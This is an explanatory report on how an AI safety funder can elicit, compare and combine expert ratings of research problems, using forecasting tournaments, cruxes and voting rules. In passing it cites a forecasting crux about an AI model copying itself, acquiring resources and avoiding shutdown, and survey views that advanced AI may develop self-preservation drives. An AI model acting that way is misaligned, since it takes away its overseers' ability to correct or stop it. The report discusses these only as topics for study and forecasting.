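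Good seed questions are hard to find in AI. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), a facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices and then asked the same experts very similar questions about future changes. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends seed questions about future events. An AI funder could ask what score the best model will reach on a benchmark by June, or how often hired attackers will get into a particular system. But someone who answers these well may still judge poorly whether to spend $5 million on mathematical guarantees.

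The standard calibration score also assumes that the seed questions are unrelated. If most of them concern how fast models will improve and progress that year is surprising, every expert will miss in the same direction, and a well-calibrated expert can get a very poor score for what is effectively one mistake. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real social-science studies, Calleo's main estimates imply that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

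It is not clear that the weights improve on a simple average. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and Goossens compared the two using the method's own score and the same seed questions that had set the weights. A fair comparison would use new questions. For a funder with only three advisers and no obvious seed questions, the method is probably not worth the effort.

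### Scoring ideas on separate criteria

Medical funders have a longer record of asking experts to rank research. One popular method comes from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI). Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, who led the method's development, describes the steps:

1. The organisers settle the context, including whom the research should help, by when, and how much risk the funders will take. They also choose the criteria. The usual five are whether research could answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or programme, whether people could deliver and afford it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would make health more equal.
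2. Dozens of experts each propose several research ideas. The organisers merge duplicates, often leaving 100 to 200.
3. The experts score every idea on every criterion. A yes counts as 1, a no as 0 and an informed "undecided" as 0.5. Experts who do not know enough leave a blank.
4. An idea's score on a criterion is the average of the answers, ignoring blanks. Its overall score is the average across the criteria. Funders, patients or the public can give some criteria more weight.

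If 24 of 40 experts say yes, six are undecided, six say no and four leave the question blank, the score is 27 out of 36, or 75%.

Some exercises break the criteria down further. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia* split "answerable" into three questions: whether the research question was well framed, whether a study could answer it with existing capacity, and whether the study would get ethical approval. This would be useful in AI, where a low tractability rating can mean several things. An expert may give weight security a 2 because the research is too hard, because $10 million is too little, or because AI companies would not adopt the result, and a funder could do something about the last two.

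CHNRI exercises show the same effect of time limits as the IAPS survey. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the first 50 exercises and found that 47 looked ten years ahead or less. Research on delivering existing treatments often ranked highest. Rudan and colleagues attribute this partly to the short horizon and think it very likely that more basic research would have ranked higher if the exercises had looked 20 or 30 years ahead.

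In an earlier article in the same series, *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (2016), Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens tested how the number of experts affects a ranking. They drew random samples from 91 people who had scored 205 ideas about newborn health. Samples of 15 people typically reproduced 12 of the full group's top 20 ideas, and samples of 55 reproduced 15. Larger samples added little. Chance alone would have matched about two. By this standard, even the 16 people who rated the detection of hidden abilities are few, let alone the three who rated the top item in the IAPS survey.

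A stable ranking can still depend on who is in the group. In the same exercise, the median score for potential impact was 54% among experts based in low- and middle-income countries and 32% among those in high-income countries. Researchers and non-researchers shared only ten of their top 20 ideas, though some of that difference is probably chance. At a World Health Organization meeting in 2009, Rudan asked representatives of funding agencies to rank lists of ten priorities and divide an imaginary $100 among them. Their views often differed from the researchers' views.

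### Experts rating their own fields

People may overrate the field they work in, out of self-interest or because they know its promise best. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the answers were anonymous. They asked people to rate only areas within their expertise, partly in the hope that any bias would be similar across areas. A little evidence suggests that insiders do not always promote their own field. The four areas in the theory of deep learning, each with three raters, had average importance ratings between 2.00 and 2.67.

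The Delphi study has a similar problem, since the experts on a risk may be unusually worried about it. But one of its results suggests that specialists are not always the most worried. The people who knew most about overreliance on AI ranked it 20th for severity, while it came eighth when all the experts could choose their top concerns. These were different questions, so the results do not show which group was right.

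A funder can ask all its experts to name their fields and rate some problems outside them, then compare each problem's average rating with and without insiders. A larger panel also helps by reducing each expert's influence. In a CHNRI exercise with 50 scorers, one person who changes a no to a yes on a criterion raises an idea's score on it by two percentage points. But a larger panel offers no protection if most of its members come from the same field.

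### Low response

O'Brien and colleagues got responses from 10% of the people they invited, and Saeri and colleagues from 20% of the 826 whose invitations they could track. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and report a response rate of 7.6%. That rate counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed are about 4% of the number invited.

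A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, but this is hard to check. Saeri and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are more worried about it than other experts. Sending more invitations does not solve the problem. O'Donovan and colleagues had 80 times as many respondents as O'Brien and colleagues, but a smaller share of the people they invited responded.

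More than 60% of the nearly 5,000 people approached for the first 50 CHNRI exercises responded initially. A funder would probably learn more from choosing 60 people carefully and persuading 45 of them to answer than from emailing thousands. Paying experts might help, and O'Brien and colleagues are considering it for future surveys.

### Researchers as forecasters

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for predictions. They criticise a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. In their view, asking such questions treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. In summer 2024 they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).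 Existential risk made up 3.4%.

This is good evidence that researchers' worries vary widely, but weak evidence that they consider extinction unlikely, because someone who puts the chance at 5% may still worry more about losing their job. A list of worries is also little help in setting a budget, which depends on how much good the money would do.

The Delphi study partly addresses the objection by letting unsure experts spread their 100 points over several levels of harm. Saeri and colleagues also defend choosing specialists over people with a record of accurate forecasts, arguing that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They concede that specialists may be less well calibrated, and that earlier research found specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. They take some comfort that their results were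 within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms, but that range is wide enough to include both 2% and 20%.

Researchers' views are probably more reliable on tractability than on catastrophic risk. Someone who has run an evaluations team knows roughly what $1 million spent on evaluations can achieve, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI system causing a million deaths.

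### Questions for the example fund

Dividing 100 points forces advisers P, Q and R to compare the problems, whereas on a five-point scale they could have given every problem a 5. But the points do not show what the advisers expect the money to achieve.

The fund could ask about that directly, using the signs of progress on its problem list. For weight security, it could ask how likely hired attackers with a set budget are to fail to copy a model's weights two years from now. It would ask for one estimate if the fund spends nothing on the problem and another if it spends $5 million. An adviser who answers 20% and 35% thinks the money would add 15 percentage points to the chance that the attackers fail, on top of what AI companies and other funders will achieve anyway. Repeating the question for $10 million and $20 million would show whether an adviser doubts the research itself or only the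 size of the grant.

Each adviser would then estimate the benefit of solving each problem, using the same unit for all of them, and how likely companies or governments are to use the result. Advisers would also name any problem they work on or have applied for funding to work on.

It makes sense to collect the first answers separately, so that nobody copies a more senior colleague. The advisers could then read one another's reasons and revise their answers once, as in a Delphi study. The fund would keep both versions and ask why each answer changed, since an adviser may have found a mistake or simply moved towards the majority.

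## Finding out why experts disagree

Once P, Q and R have explained their ratings, the fund can sort their disagreements by what would settle them. Some will disappear when the advisers agree on what a word means. Others won't be settled within the fund's two years, so the fund will have to set its budget despite them.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs must arrive at the same probability once each one's estimate is common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* mentions doubts about whether this result applies to real disputes, mainly because people do not start from the same beliefs. P, Q and R could therefore read all of one another's reasons and still disagree, without any of them having made a mistake.

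### What would settle a disagreement

| The advisers disagree about | Example from the fund | What would settle it | What the fund should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | P files tests for hidden goals under A, and R files them under B | A shared definition | Rewrite the entry and ask again |
| Facts about AI systems | Whether current models can prove theorems that problem C needs | A published result or a quick experiment | Look it up or ask a specialist |
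| Forecasts | Whether thieves will copy a leading model's weights by 2028 | Time | Collect dated probabilities |
| How research leads to safety | Whether a proof about idealised training applies to real models | Research, in part | Write out the argument and find the weakest step |
| Values | How to weigh a small chance of extinction against harm to people today | No evidence can | Decide for itself |

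It makes sense to check first whether experts understand the terms the same way, because differences in meaning are very easy to resolve. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found that they often understood the same question in subtly different ways. Asked about an "existential catastrophe", some talked about AI seizing power and others about permanent damage to society. Saeri and colleagues explain that one purpose of the repeated rounds in a Delphi study is to remove this kind of disagreement.

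To settle disagreements about facts, the fund may need to consult people outside its panel. According to *Dan Braun's Shortform*, funders ask top interpretability researchers about proposals far less often than those researchers could handle. A half-hour call with one of them might settle a question that three generalists would debate for a week.

The fund is responsible for making the value judgments. An expert in finding planted goals inside a model has no special authority on how much a death in 2060 matters compared with one in 2027. The fund can ask its advisers what solving each problem would achieve and for whom, then decide for itself how much each outcome matters.

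Some disagreements are not worth settling. P gives interpretability 15 points and Q gives it 12, a difference too small to change the budget much.

### How far debate moves people

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether experts come to agree when given enough time to argue. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the design. Participants first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters and experts discussed theirs in separate groups. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions they also rewarded people for predicting their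 peers' forecasts, which gives people a reason to think hard about the year 2100 without waiting until then for the reward.

According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups' views hardly converged.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Institute's second attempt, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 people concerned about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

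The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons other than the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

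Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the lack of movement. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But Rosenberg and colleagues found a large disagreement about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as halving the population or making most people's lives miserable.

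The two groups reached these dates with different ideas about how to reason. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Q and P may disagree about mathematical guarantees for much the same reason.

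Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of the concerned ones. People with milder differences might change their views more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% found it too complicated for a yes or no. It also found that scholars rarely abandoned their original theory.

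### How much the best cruxes explained

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view. Participants in the 2023 project looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In a typical pair of one concerned and one sceptical participant, the two were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer would narrow the gap to 21.5 points on average, a reduction of about 5%.

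Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies or from seeing an AI system seek power harmfully. Evidence that mattered a great deal to one group would often not change the other's views. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

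Cruxes may still be useful to a funder. The participants were trying to settle what will happen to humanity by 2100, and little that happens by 2030 bears directly on that. Advisers are more likely to agree on what would show whether a research method works on a large model within two years, because that question is much narrower.

### Whose forecasts turned out better

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts 8.6%.

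The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Their better record on AI may therefore owe as much to optimism about technology as to knowledge of the subject.

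Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so a funder cannot use the results to decide which group to believe about extinction.

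### Whether the sceptics just haven't read the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, out of 1,090 contacted. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that its makers could always switch it off and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation.

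Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

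There is little evidence that experts disagree because some of them haven't seen the arguments. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think others exaggerated the risk, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also cause the familiarity, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short articles, ranging from a textbook author's case for concern to an ordinary news story, and none of them changed views much. A shared briefing is still worth giving to the fund's advisers, because it is cheap and ensures that nobody has missed an argument, but it probably won't get them to agree.

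### The dispute over theoretical alignment research

The fund's advisers disagree most about Problem C (mathematical guarantees), which has a close counterpart in a real funding decision. Resolution is a new nonprofit whose founders come from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution, which aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

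Resolution's founders argue that AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear. The companies' methods work, but nobody has a principled account of when they will fail, so nobody can be confident before training a superintelligent system that it will be safe. Resolution wants reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in situations its makers cannot control.

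One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely if training time, data and similar quantities are large enough. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to change that. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

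The plan depends heavily on AI doing much of the research. Coding agents can now run experiments, and models have begun to produce new mathematics, such as the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Resolution argues that theory and automation suit each other because AI produces a lot of work that only looks like progress. Proofs and experiments catch different errors, so using both catches more of them.

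Coefficient Giving says its $160 million grant to Resolution is its largest ever for AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

Resolution acknowledges that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their leading models. It knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and it is not confident that automation will work in time. AI is still worse than the best researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving, and mistakes in that judgement are hard to catch.

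Researchers who favour empirical work have broader doubts. Over-reliance on theoretical argument was one of the mistakes McLean's interviewees most often attributed to the AI safety community. They were most excited about interpretability, tests of models' outward behaviour, and governance. The theory of deep learning got the lowest ratings in the IAPS survey. But McLean finished interviewing in February 2024 and the IAPS survey closed in March 2025, before most of the progress in AI mathematics on which Resolution's plan depends. The interviews and survey are good evidence that many researchers distrusted theory done by people, but weaker evidence about theory done largely by machines.

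The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), another new nonprofit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields, also supports the case for theory. It argues that testing is crucial for finding failures but cannot show that an important class of failures is absent.

### Writing the argument as a chain of claims

A funder can make a dispute like this easier to handle by writing the argument as a chain of claims, all of which must be true for the research to make AI safer. Each adviser then puts a probability on each claim, assuming that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole chain. Here is a chain for problem C, with invented numbers:

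| Claim | Q | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By the end of 2027, AI systems greatly speed up theoretical work on alignment | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 2. With their help, researchers prove a guarantee for a training method that companies could use | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 3. Real neural networks fit the proof's assumptions well enough for the guarantee to hold in practice | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 4. AI companies adopt the method before they build the systems that need it | 50% | 40% | 5% |
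| **All four** | **13.5%** | **1.6%** | **1.1%** |

To find which claim accounts for most of the disagreement between two advisers, the fund replaces one adviser's numbers with the other's, one claim at a time. If P accepted Q's figure for claim 3, P's total would rise from 1.6% to 8%. No other single change would take it above 2%. P and Q therefore disagree mostly about claim 3, whether proofs apply to real networks.

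R also ranks C last, but for a different reason. R largely accepts the science but doubts that companies will adopt the result in time. Replacing R's figure for claim 4 with Q's would raise R's total from 1.1% to 10.8%, while doing the same for claim 3 would raise it only to 1.4%. A strong theoretical result would therefore impress P but barely change R's total. This difference could not be seen from the ratings alone, which were 10 points from P and 5 from R.

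Chains of probabilities are biased against ambitious ideas, because each added step lowers the total. Five steps at 80% each come to 33%, and an opponent can make almost any plan look hopeless by splitting them into ten without raising their probabilities to match. A chain also covers only one route to success, while funders can support several lines of research in the hope that at least one works. Five independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of at least one success.

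Resolution's attempts all rely on automation, however, so they are not independent. Suppose automation has a 50% chance of working, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success if it does and no chance if it doesn't. Each attempt still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 34%. The fund should ask advisers what other routes could reach the same goal, and what could block all the routes at once.

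The chain also gives the chance that the research succeeds, but not how much the fund's money would add. Resolution already has $160 million, so another $5 million would increase its funding by only about 3%. A small fund might do more by paying for what Resolution leaves out. For example, Resolution does not currently plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring. It also worries that it may reduce their opportunities by hiring people who would otherwise mentor them or lead new groups.

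### Giving the crux a date and a criterion

P and Q could argue about claim 3 indefinitely, because "well enough" has no clear meaning. They need a testable claim, one with a date and a criterion by which outsiders could judge it true or false. They might agree on this one:

*By 31 December 2027, a team will use theory to predict, before training, how often each of ten language models will misbehave in situations unlike its training. For at least eight models, its prediction will be closer than one that experienced evaluators make by testing smaller models.*

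The advisers would have to settle the details in advance, including the minimum size of the models and what counts as misbehaviour. P and Q could each choose one judge and agree on a third. The advisers should also decide what happens if nobody attempts the predictions. Calling the claim void seems fairer than calling it false, since the cause would more likely be a lack of funding than a weakness in the theory.

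Next, each adviser says how likely the claim is to come true and what they would then think of claim 3.

| Adviser | Chance that the test succeeds | Claim 3 now | Claim 3 after a success | Claim 3 after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 40% | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| P | 10% | 10% | 55% | 5% |

An adviser's present view must equal the average of the views they would hold after each of the two possible results, weighted by how likely they think each result is. For P, 10% of 55 plus 90% of 5 makes 10. If the numbers don't add up, the adviser has either misjudged the test or not thought through what it would show.

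P and Q are now 40 points apart on claim 3, and either result would bring them within 25. Both results can narrow the gap because P and Q expect different ones. If they gave the test the same chance of success and Q stayed above P either way, the gap would on average be as wide after the test as before it, so if one result narrowed the gap, the other would widen it. The most useful tests are therefore often ones whose results the advisers predict differently.

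P and Q would still disagree considerably after the test. After a failure, Q would give the whole chain an 8% chance and P would give it 0.8%. After a success, Q would give it 22% and P 9%. Deciding whether those changes justify the cost of the test requires a separate calculation.

R needs a different test, perhaps whether a leading AI company reports by the same date that a theoretical safety result changed how it trained a released model. The conditions on Resolution's last $52 million would not settle either dispute, because they concern hiring and computing. Meeting them would show that the organisation had grown, but not that proofs apply to real networks or that companies will use them.

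Claim 1 depends partly on what AI can already do, and good tests of that exist. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The organisers fixed the dates beforehand, allowed each system one attempt per problem, and had about 30 experts grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. In June, Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reported that the best model in the previous round had solved six or seven of the ten problems. But mathematicians had already chosen and stated the problems, and Resolution expects choosing problems well to be the hardest part of theoretical work to automate. The fund could adapt the design by asking AI systems to propose definitions and conjectures for alignment and having experts grade them blind.

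### Who can forecast the cruxes

P and Q both have a stake in claim 3, so the fund may want a forecast from someone else.

When choosing a panel of experts, it helps to know which kinds of expert have done well on similar questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of who gets them right. It cites an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. By the second year, only the machine-learning researchers had corrected for this.

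Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, are harder to use for this purpose. A funder wants to know what a grant would change, but traders can only bet on what happens if the grant goes ahead. Suppose traders think the fund will give C $10 million only if early results look good. The market will then show a high chance of success with the grant, even if the money makes no difference. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, argues that no wording of the rules can fix this.

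The same post describes a newer option, AI forecasting. One AI system read about a project to end the common cold and put the chance of halving US respiratory infections by 2040 at 7%. A second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The first forecast took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, the fund could get forecasts on a hundred cruxes for $800.

These systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on the questions used to test them. *AIA Forecaster* reported in November 2025 that one system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same for several more in July 2026. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'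 services, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the ten best, so a funder should choose a few systems with good records rather than average all those available.

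Cruxes about AI research differ from most test questions, which ask about things like elections and share prices. Some test questions also give the forecaster a market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat the price it was given. No market exists for claim 3, so an AI system would have to forecast it without a market price.

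Astral Codex Ten's author also asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. The author, whose political movement is working for such a treaty, did not give up on it and suspected that the question was too unusual for the systems to judge well. That may be right, but anyone could dismiss an unwelcome forecast this way. Before it sees the answers, the fund should decide which questions it trusts an AI system to forecast. For the others, it can still use the system to look for evidence that the advisers have missed.

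### Whether testable claims favour research that is easy to measure

If the fund requires claims it can check by 2027, it may come to favour A over C regardless of their merits, much as the word "measurable" may have favoured evaluations in the IAPS survey.

Experience in consciousness research supports this worry. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* comes from an adversarial collaboration between proponents of rival theories. Each experiment in such a project needs a prediction from every theory, and the search for a suitable experiment can lead to a test of something peripheral to the theories. P and Q's test with ten language models could have the same fault. Q might accept it because it is the only test available within two years, while believing that the real value of theory lies elsewhere.

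A funder who accepts only demonstrations also favours the sceptics before any discussion begins. The sceptics in the 2023 project wanted real demonstrations, while the concerned group was readier to act on theoretical arguments.

Defenders of testable claims can reply that a criterion need not be a benchmark score. First Proof relies on expert referees, and a panel could likewise judge whether a theoretical result was important. Theory may even be easier to check than other research. Resolution argues that theory has more sources of ground truth than work that aims only to raise a score, since a proof is either valid or not. This argument holds for claim 2 but does not help with claim 3, because a valid proof can rest on assumptions that no real network satisfies.

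The fund can ask for testable claims without making them a condition of funding. The claims are meant to show why advisers disagree and what would change their minds. If Q says that nothing likely to happen before 2028 would change Q's view of C, a two-year test meant to change Q's mind would waste money. But Q's answer isn't evidence that C is a bad investment, so the fund should leave Q's 60 points as they are.

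Even so, people tend to remember a missed target and forget how little a miss was supposed to prove. The fund can guard against this by recording the advisers' numbers before any results arrive. If the test of claim 3 fails, the record will show that Q expected to drop from 50% to 30%, so nobody can reasonably treat the failure as conclusive.

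## Combining ratings that conflict

P, Q and R have explained their ratings, but they still give problem C (mathematical guarantees) 10, 60 and 5 points. The fund needs an aggregation rule, which combines the experts' ratings into a single figure for each problem. C comes second or last, depending on the rule.

### Four rules and their results

The mean adds up the advisers' points for a problem and divides by three. The median is the middle of the three ratings. A Borda count uses only the order of each adviser's ratings. With four problems, an adviser's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none. A weighted mean gives some advisers more influence, usually because they have been more accurate in the past. The last row below uses the invented weights from the example of Cooke's method (55% for P, 1% for Q and 44% for R).

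| Rule | A | B | C | D | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33.3 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | Whether support is broad or comes from one enthusiast |
| Median | 30 | 15 | 10 | 25 | How far the other ratings are from the middle one |
| Borda count | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | The size of the gaps between ratings |
| Weighted mean | 40.9 | 20.7 | 8.3 | 30.1 | Almost everything Q said |

A comes first under all four rules. C comes second under the mean, last under the median and the weighted mean, and joint last under the Borda count. Of the three rules that treat the advisers equally, only the mean depends on how strongly Q favours C. C's median would still be 10 and its Borda total 3 whether Q gave it 40 points or 100.

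The medians add up to 80, so the fund would have to scale them up before using them as shares of 100. Asking each adviser for a single favourite would produce a tie, with one vote each for A, C and D.

### When a strong opinion is information

The argument for using the mean is that it equals the expected value, because the fund gives each adviser a one-third chance of being right. C is worth 10 points if P is right, 60 if Q is right and 5 if R is right, so its expected value is 25. If the fund used the median, it would ignore the possibility that C is worth far more than P and R think, which would be a serious mistake if Q had seen something they had missed.

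This argument depends on the 60 points being Q's honest estimate. An adviser who knows the fund will use the mean has a reason to exaggerate. Q could put C first by moving 13 points from A to C, which would raise C's mean to 29.3 and lower A's to 29.0.

Q couldn't do this under the median. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a survey of research on group decisions, describes a theorem by Balinski and Laraki that explains why. An expert whose rating is above or below the median cannot pull the median closer by exaggerating that rating. Experts who only want each group rating to be close to their own therefore have no reason to lie.

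The protection fails if experts care more about which problem comes first. R's 30 points for A are the median. If R moved ten of them to D, A's median would fall to 20, and D would win with 25.

The fund can check whether advisers are exaggerating by comparing their points with their answers to more specific questions. In the chain of claims about C, Q gave the research a 13.5% chance of making AI safer, about eight times P's figure and 12 times R's. Q's 60 points are six times P's and 12 times R's, so the points are roughly in line with the probabilities. Q could have inflated the probabilities too, but several inflated numbers are harder to defend than one, especially if some of them concern claims that outsiders can test. If the raters are also applying for the money, the median is probably the safer choice.

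### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when two or more people rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- It produces a consistent order, so that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X also beats Z.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
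- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting between pairs of options fails the second condition. If three advisers rank three problems X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

The Borda count always gives a consistent order but fails the fourth condition, because adding or removing one option can change the order of two others even when no adviser changes their mind about those two. In the example fund, B and C tie with 3 points each. If the fund dropped A from the list, B would beat C by 3 to 2. If it instead split A into two entries that each adviser ranked next to each other, C would beat B by 4 to 3.

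The theorem rules out a method that works for every set of rankings. It does not show that every group decision is arbitrary or that the fund must follow a single adviser, because many sets of rankings cause no trouble. For example, P, Q and R's rankings give a consistent majority order of A, D, B, C, in which C loses to each of the others by two votes to one.

The fund also has scores, which contain more information than rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Amartya Sen showed that the theorem still applies to scores if each person uses their own unit. But if a point from P represents as much good as a point from Q, the fund can add their points, and the mean meets all five conditions.

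Giving each adviser 100 points does not create a common unit. Q may think that work on all four problems would achieve only a tenth of what P expects, in which case Q's 60 points for C represent less good than P's 10. The fixed total also brings back the problem with the fourth condition. C is ahead of D with A on the list, but if the fund dropped A and each adviser shared A's points among the other problems in proportion, D's mean would be 37.6 and C's 34.0. To make the points comparable, the fund would have to ask each adviser how much good 100 points represent, in a shared unit.

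### Multiplying importance by tractability

Many rankings combine ratings across criteria as well as across experts. In the IAPS survey, for example, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied importance by tractability. The survey's five-point scale puts answers in order, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and a 4 may not be worth twice as much as a 2. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplication has no defined meaning on scales like this.

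The survey could just as well have numbered the answers from 0 to 4. The first 11 areas would have stayed in the same order, but some of the others would have changed places:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score, numbered 1–5 | Score, numbered 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 10.00 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 10.06 |

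Numbering the answers from 0 instead of 1 would have dropped access control from 44th to 48th, but the change in the size of the scores matters more. The top area scores about four and a half times as much as the bottom one when the answers are numbered from 1, and almost ten times as much when they are numbered from 0. A funder who set budgets in proportion to these scores would more than double the ratio of the largest budget to the smallest just by relabelling the answers.

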